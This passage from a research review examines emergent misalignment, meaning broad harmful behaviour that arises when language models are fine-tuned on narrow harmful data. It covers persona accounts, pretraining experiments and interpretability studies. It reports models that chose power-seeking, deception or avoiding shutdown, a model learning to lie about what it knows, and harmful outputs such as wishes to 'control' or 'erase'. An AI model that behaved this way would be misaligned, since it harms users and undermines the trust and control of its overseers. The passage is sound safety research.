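The ranking of the constitutions changed with the training data. Among the broad models, the virtue model was the safest and the subordinate model was the least safe. Among the models trained only on harassment examples, the consequentialist one was the safest. The broad models based on the three ethical theories were about equally good at refusing to spread misinformation, but the narrow consequentialist model was worse at it than the other two. A developer who compared constitutions only on the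 kinds of request used in training could therefore choose one that does worse on other kinds.

Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of the four outlooks. They scored each model out of 8, with up to 4 points for agreeing with its own outlook more than with the others and up to 4 for agreeing with it more than the other models did.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
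|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Most models thus acquired the outlook behind their training examples, even though those examples were only replies to harmful requests. The two extreme results are less informative. The starting model already agreed with virtue ethics, and the broad subordinate model scored low mainly because it hedged, explicitly disagreeing with only 5% of the statements about deference. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a theory projects poorly if pretraining has not given the model a robust picture of someone who holds it. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it because all their models share the same pretraining.

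### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, extends the idea of personas into a general account of AI assistants. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting the next words of a speech or a story requires modeling the speaker. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

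The account predicts that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. Someone who slips security holes into a beginner's code is probably malicious or at least untrustworthy, so the account predicts broad misalignment. Someone who writes insecure code for a teacher who asked for it is only being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The account also fits the experiment with speaker labels, in which misalignment was much stronger when the character writing the insecure code was labeled "assistant".

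Marks and colleagues argue that training would rely on personas rather than some other rule because reusing a character the model can already simulate is a simple way to fit the examples, and because deep learning probably favours reusing existing mechanisms over building new ones. This claim about inductive bias makes the pretrained prior more specific by describing it as a distribution over characters.

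But the rule does not specify how probable each character is. Careless and sarcastic programmers also write insecure code, and the rule does not explain why a model would act on malice more than on carelessness. Once a result is known, one can usually name a character that fits it. Stronger evidence comes from predictions that could have failed, such as the prediction that the same code would have different effects in the two kinds of request.

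Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of views and do not think current evidence settles which is right. At one end, the language model has no goals of its own and only simulates the Assistant. At the other, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to simulate, and its choices could serve a goal that no single character has.

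One of their observations is evidence against the view that a trained assistant is still purely a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and a very harmful one. When the model continued the message, the coin chose the preferred task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1%. Across many variants, the underlying pretrained model usually gave each outcome about 50%. The assistant's preferences thus affected text outside its own replies.

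They also worry about a streetlight effect. Researchers may find it easier to interpret the internal features a model keeps from pretraining than those it acquires later, in which case the evidence would overstate the role of personas. Heavier training after pretraining may also make the account less accurate in future models, though they had not seen this during 2025.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the closer a prompt is to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment on the standard questions fell by about half. They reject the idea that the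 model switches to an evil persona.

These results are strong evidence against a single persona that appears equally in every conversation, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional personas, which appear only with certain cues. Such personas would also produce more harm near the training data. The correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

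### What answers alone cannot separate

All these experiments evaluate a fine-tuned model by its answers to a list of questions. If a model gives no misaligned answer in 800 attempts, 100 for each of eight questions, its true rate of misaligned answers on those questions is probably below 0.4%. But the teaching-control models also passed the standard questions, and they gave misaligned answers when a remark about a class accompanied the question. A test can rule out harm that depends on a cue only if it includes the cue.

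A model's answers also do not show why training favours a broad lesson over a narrow one. The pretrained prior, the learning algorithm and accidental features of the examples, such as their format or length, all contribute to each result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, varied the learning schedule and did not find a clearly better-aligned model that fitted the narrow data equally well. Such a model may not exist, or the training method may rarely reach it. The second happened when ordinary training on tissue slides kept returning nearly the same classifier although others fitted the data. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the pretraining or examine the model's internal workings.

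Finally, two different mechanisms can give identical answers in training. In an example by Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training teaches the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Only the first involves a dishonest character. The two mechanisms might give different answers to a question that mentions the Olympics but asks about a 2022 election, which Alice could answer and Bob could not.

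## Experiments that change or probe the pretrained model

Most experiments on narrow fine-tuning start every run from the same pretrained weights and change the examples. In the prior-odds formula, this changes the likelihood ratio but not the prior odds. A more direct test of the pretrained prior keeps the fine-tuning examples fixed and changes the pretraining. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in how far the fine-tuned behavior generalizes must then come from pretraining. Nobody did this with the time-series model TimesFM, so the source of its bias towards the sine wave remains unknown.

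Because pretraining is expensive, researchers can instead measure or alter the internal activity of one pretrained model while keeping the examples the same.

### Pretraining on artificial worlds

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, replaced language with an artificial world, which made repeated pretraining practical. The world has 64 hidden symbols, called steps. A prompt consists of a task label and a random walk through three to six steps. The model receives each step only as a short string of tokens generated by that step's own small grammar, so the same step can look different each time, as one idea can appear in different words. A domain determines which 16 steps a walk can visit and in what order. A task determines which steps of the walk form the answer.

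Every task has two acceptable answers. For the easiest task, they are the last and first steps of the walk. For the hardest, a hidden rule divides the steps into two sets, and each answer lists the visited steps from one set. Neither answer is inherently worse, and the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" reflect only the order in which training teaches them.

Askin and colleagues pretrained four copies of GPT-2 small, a network with about 124 million weights, on data in which the misaligned answer made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then gave all four copies the same alignment training, which taught the aligned answer in all 96 combinations of eight domains and twelve tasks. Next, they gave all four the same narrow fine-tuning, on 128 examples of the misaligned answer in a single combination. They ran this fine-tuning once with the easiest task and once with the hardest,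 and measured how often the models gave the misaligned answer in the other 95 combinations.

With the easiest task, the rate outside the fine-tuned combination was 15% to 18% for every pretraining mixture. With the hardest, it rose from about 7% at the lowest share to about 15% at the highest. A model that learned the fine-tuned behavior more thoroughly might also show it more often elsewhere, so the researchers divided the rate outside the fine-tuned combination by the rate within it. For the hardest task, this ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.37. These figures imply that the rate within the fine-tuned combination rose only from about 35% to about 40%, so most of the doubling came from the behavior carrying over more to other combinations.

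The same 128 examples therefore had different effects off their support depending on what the model had seen before. But the evidence comes from only one model per mixture. The paper's appendix also defines the rate elsewhere without subtracting the rate before narrow fine-tuning, so some of the rise may be misaligned answers that alignment training had failed to remove. The pretraining mixture does not always matter, since the result for the easiest task was flat.

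In a related run, Askin and colleagues excluded two domains from every stage of training. After narrow fine-tuning on the easiest task in one domain, the misaligned answer to that task became more common in all ten domains, including the two excluded ones, reaching 51% to 64%. The model had evidently learned a domain-independent rule for the task, and fine-tuning changed that rule in every domain.

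### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining data include a lot of text about AI, from technical papers to fiction about murderous robots. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this text affects a model's behaviour by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

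Each test question gives an AI two possible actions, one of which would typically help it gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents around one set of questions and held out a second set, drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions used for the documents | Held-out questions |
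|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 6% on the held-out questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers from the documents. The effect also remained after the usual later training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When a system prompt then asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. However, the model whose pretraining included documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so later training did not preserve the order set by pretraining.

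Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same narrow fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. All four developed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining mixture gave consistently lower rates of it. Pretraining had a lasting effect on the models' default behaviour, but no clear effect on how they generalised from harmful examples.

The two results can perhaps be reconciled using the prior-odds formula, though this explanation is untested. Stories about well-behaved AI might make a helpful assistant much more probable at the outset. But harmful examples rule out the helpful assistant however probable it was, and the odds between narrow and general harm stay the same. The documents would change the outcome only if they made narrow harm more probable relative to general harm, and Tice and colleagues did not write them for that purpose. They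 also trained only one model per mixture, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and they measured behaviour mainly by choices between two written options.

### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a pattern in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that could explain broad misalignment. This model is an open assistant with 14 billion weights and 5,120 activations per token at each layer.

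Nadaf studied the model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was given the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. In each of four domains, the main directions of this difference formed a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.0008. A similar comparison of writing styles gave a mostly separate subspace.

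To test whether the subspace causes misalignment, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Removing a direction sets the activations' component along it to zero, so removing (1, 0) turns the activations (3, 4) into (0, 4).

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed | 0.0% |
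| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction to the untouched model caused no misalignment at any strength, but the right internal signal was enough to bring out broadly harmful answers. The untouched model could therefore already produce such answers. This supports the persona selection model's idea that fine-tuning makes use of a character the model can already represent.

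Removing the subspace from the weight gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, had almost no effect on misalignment (26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction). Fine-tuning apparently produced the same activity through other changes to the weights. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so a fine-tuned model may also produce harmful answers in other ways.

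The 0.0% is less impressive than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training domain, where its score for reproducing the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention prevented the model from learning either the narrow lesson or the broad one, both of which would have fitted the examples, so it did not lead the model to choose the narrow one. Nadaf acknowledges that removing the subspace may have removed the ability to portray any bad character.

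It is also unclear where the subspace came from, since Nadaf extracted it from a model already trained as an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining in the open model OLMo-3-7B, and that these directions could still steer the finished assistant. This makes it plausible that Nadaf's subspace also formed during pretraining, although the two studies used different models and extraction methods.

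### Predicting misalignment question by question

Fine-tuned models misbehave much more on some questions than on others, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which ones. They recorded activations for each question in Qwen models with 32 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on risky financial advice or insecure code. A linear regression on the earlier activations predicted about 20% to 50% of the variance in how harmless the fine-tuned models' answers were. Guessing the average score for every question gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points out of 100, and using the activations reduced it to 16 to 21. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the assistant model.

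The prior thus explains part of the variation, and the training data explain another part, since the same model gave different patterns of scores when fine-tuned on different narrow datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) supports this with tests of eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, such as deception, discrimination or abuse.

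But the unexplained 50% to 80% also includes random variation between answers and anything that a linear regression on one layer misses, so it does not measure the training data's influence. The explained part also depends on the prompts, not only on a particular model's prior. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each of 240 prompts left for a coherent but harmful answer, and prompts with more room generally led to more misalignment. A request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little room in any model, and activations reflect such differences between prompts as well as anything specific to the model.

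Zhang and colleagues also found that questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts shifted in a more similar direction during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for only 26%. The overall finding is consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that prompts closer to the training data bring out more harm.

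### Twenty-nine learning schedules

Zhang and colleagues also kept the model and the data fixed and varied the learning algorithm. If some weights fit the narrow examples without causing broad harm, a different path through training might reach them. The researchers fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, which control how the size of each training step changes over time. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

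They looked for pairs of runs in which one run fitted the training data better and also gave better-aligned answers. On a set of 24 questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With more questions, it shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harm. The advantage on the small set was mostly luck. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it was.

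The null result comes from one model and one domain, and all 29 runs minimised the same loss from the same starting weights. Changing the step size was not enough in these runs, but a different loss might work. Zhang and colleagues mention Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. If they are right, a narrow solution exists, and ordinary fine-tuning is biased against it.

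### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Fine-tuning on insecure code might erode a model's safety training rather than teach it a general lesson. Assistants learn to avoid harm partly through safety training after pretraining, and examples of insecure code do nothing to maintain it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that this erosion returns the model to the behaviour of its pretrained version.

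Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions assigned similarly high probabilities to a test answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the assistant assigned it a much lower one. For continuations of "I wish I could", the assistant put more probability on words such as "help", while the other two spread probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

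*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to erode a model's safety even when the data is harmless, such as maths problems. Even if fine-tuning at first changes the weights only in directions that do not affect safety, the curvature of the loss surface gradually turns gradient descent towards directions that do. The theory predicts that early in training the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

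Not every kind of further training causes broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the misaligned ones but with good replies, and found almost no misalignment. In Nadaf's experiments, training on a mixture of bad data from four domains led to 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% for a harmless mixture of the same size. Tice and colleagues trained their finished assistants on a further 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the rate of misaligned choices hardly changed. Training on maths problems could still cause damage, consistent with these results, if it mainly affects refusals. Domingues and colleagues treat a greater willingness to fulfil harmful requests as a separate failure from emergent misalignment.

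Harmless controls do not refute Giordani's account, in which insecure code actively counteracts safety training. Giordani found that insecure code and the same code requested for teaching produced weight gradients that were often unrelated or opposed. But Giordani's account implies that the fine-tuned model would resemble the pretrained one. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers of all three versions of the same Qwen model on a scale where 100 is completely harmless.

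| Question | Pretrained | Assistant | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having had enough of one's husband | 68 | 99 | 94 |
| Views on gender roles | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| What the model would wish for | 90 | 100 | 78 |
| Making a quick buck, with a template for the answer | 96 | 100 | 74 |

On the first two questions, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the assistant. On the last two, its average harmfulness was higher than the pretrained model's had ever been, which a return to pretrained behaviour cannot explain. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model does not follow instructions well and needed a different prompt format.

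The model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on stories of well-behaved AI provides stronger evidence. It made only 9% misaligned choices before any safety training, so if training on bad advice only uncovered its pretrained behaviour, it should have stayed fairly well behaved. Instead, it became as misaligned as the other models. Nadaf's injection experiment also produced misalignment without changing any weights, so misalignment does not require erasing safety training.

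Misaligned models also recover more easily than one would expect if their safety training were gone. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 4,100 good examples from one domain and task, such as summaries about sport. In most cases misalignment fell to near zero, whichever domain and task had caused it.

Some erosion probably occurs. Nadaf measured how the first step of fine-tuning changes the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary chat raised it slightly more than insecure code did, and the effect of insecure code was only about 7% larger than that of the same code requested for teaching. Most of this early change therefore happens with any training text, and the part that depends on harmful intent is small but consistent. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the competing explanations cannot yet be tested against each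 other, because each is based on different models, data and training methods.

### Small models and large ones

Researchers have changed the pretraining only in small models. The experiments with controlled mixtures used GPT-2 small and an artificial language, and Askin and colleagues say that repeating them with natural language would be prohibitively expensive. The experiments on text about AI used models with up to 6.9 billion weights, which Tice and colleagues describe as far behind the frontier and orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial models. They cite evidence from Ji and colleagues (2025) that the influence of pretraining grows with model size, but do not know how the effects they found would scale.

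Internal measurements have been made on somewhat larger models, with 14 billion weights for the subspace and 32 billion for the predictions and learning schedules. Nearly all of these are Qwen models. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a similar direction in two other sizes of Qwen model and that misalignment fell in both. But when they steered a 7-billion-weight model away from the direction during fine-tuning, instead of removing it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

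The evidence on large commercial assistants such as GPT-4o comes from changing the fine-tuning data and examining internal features, not from changing pretraining. Results from smaller models may not carry over, because the effect can differ. Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the same code requested for teaching. The teaching version had hardly affected GPT-4o.
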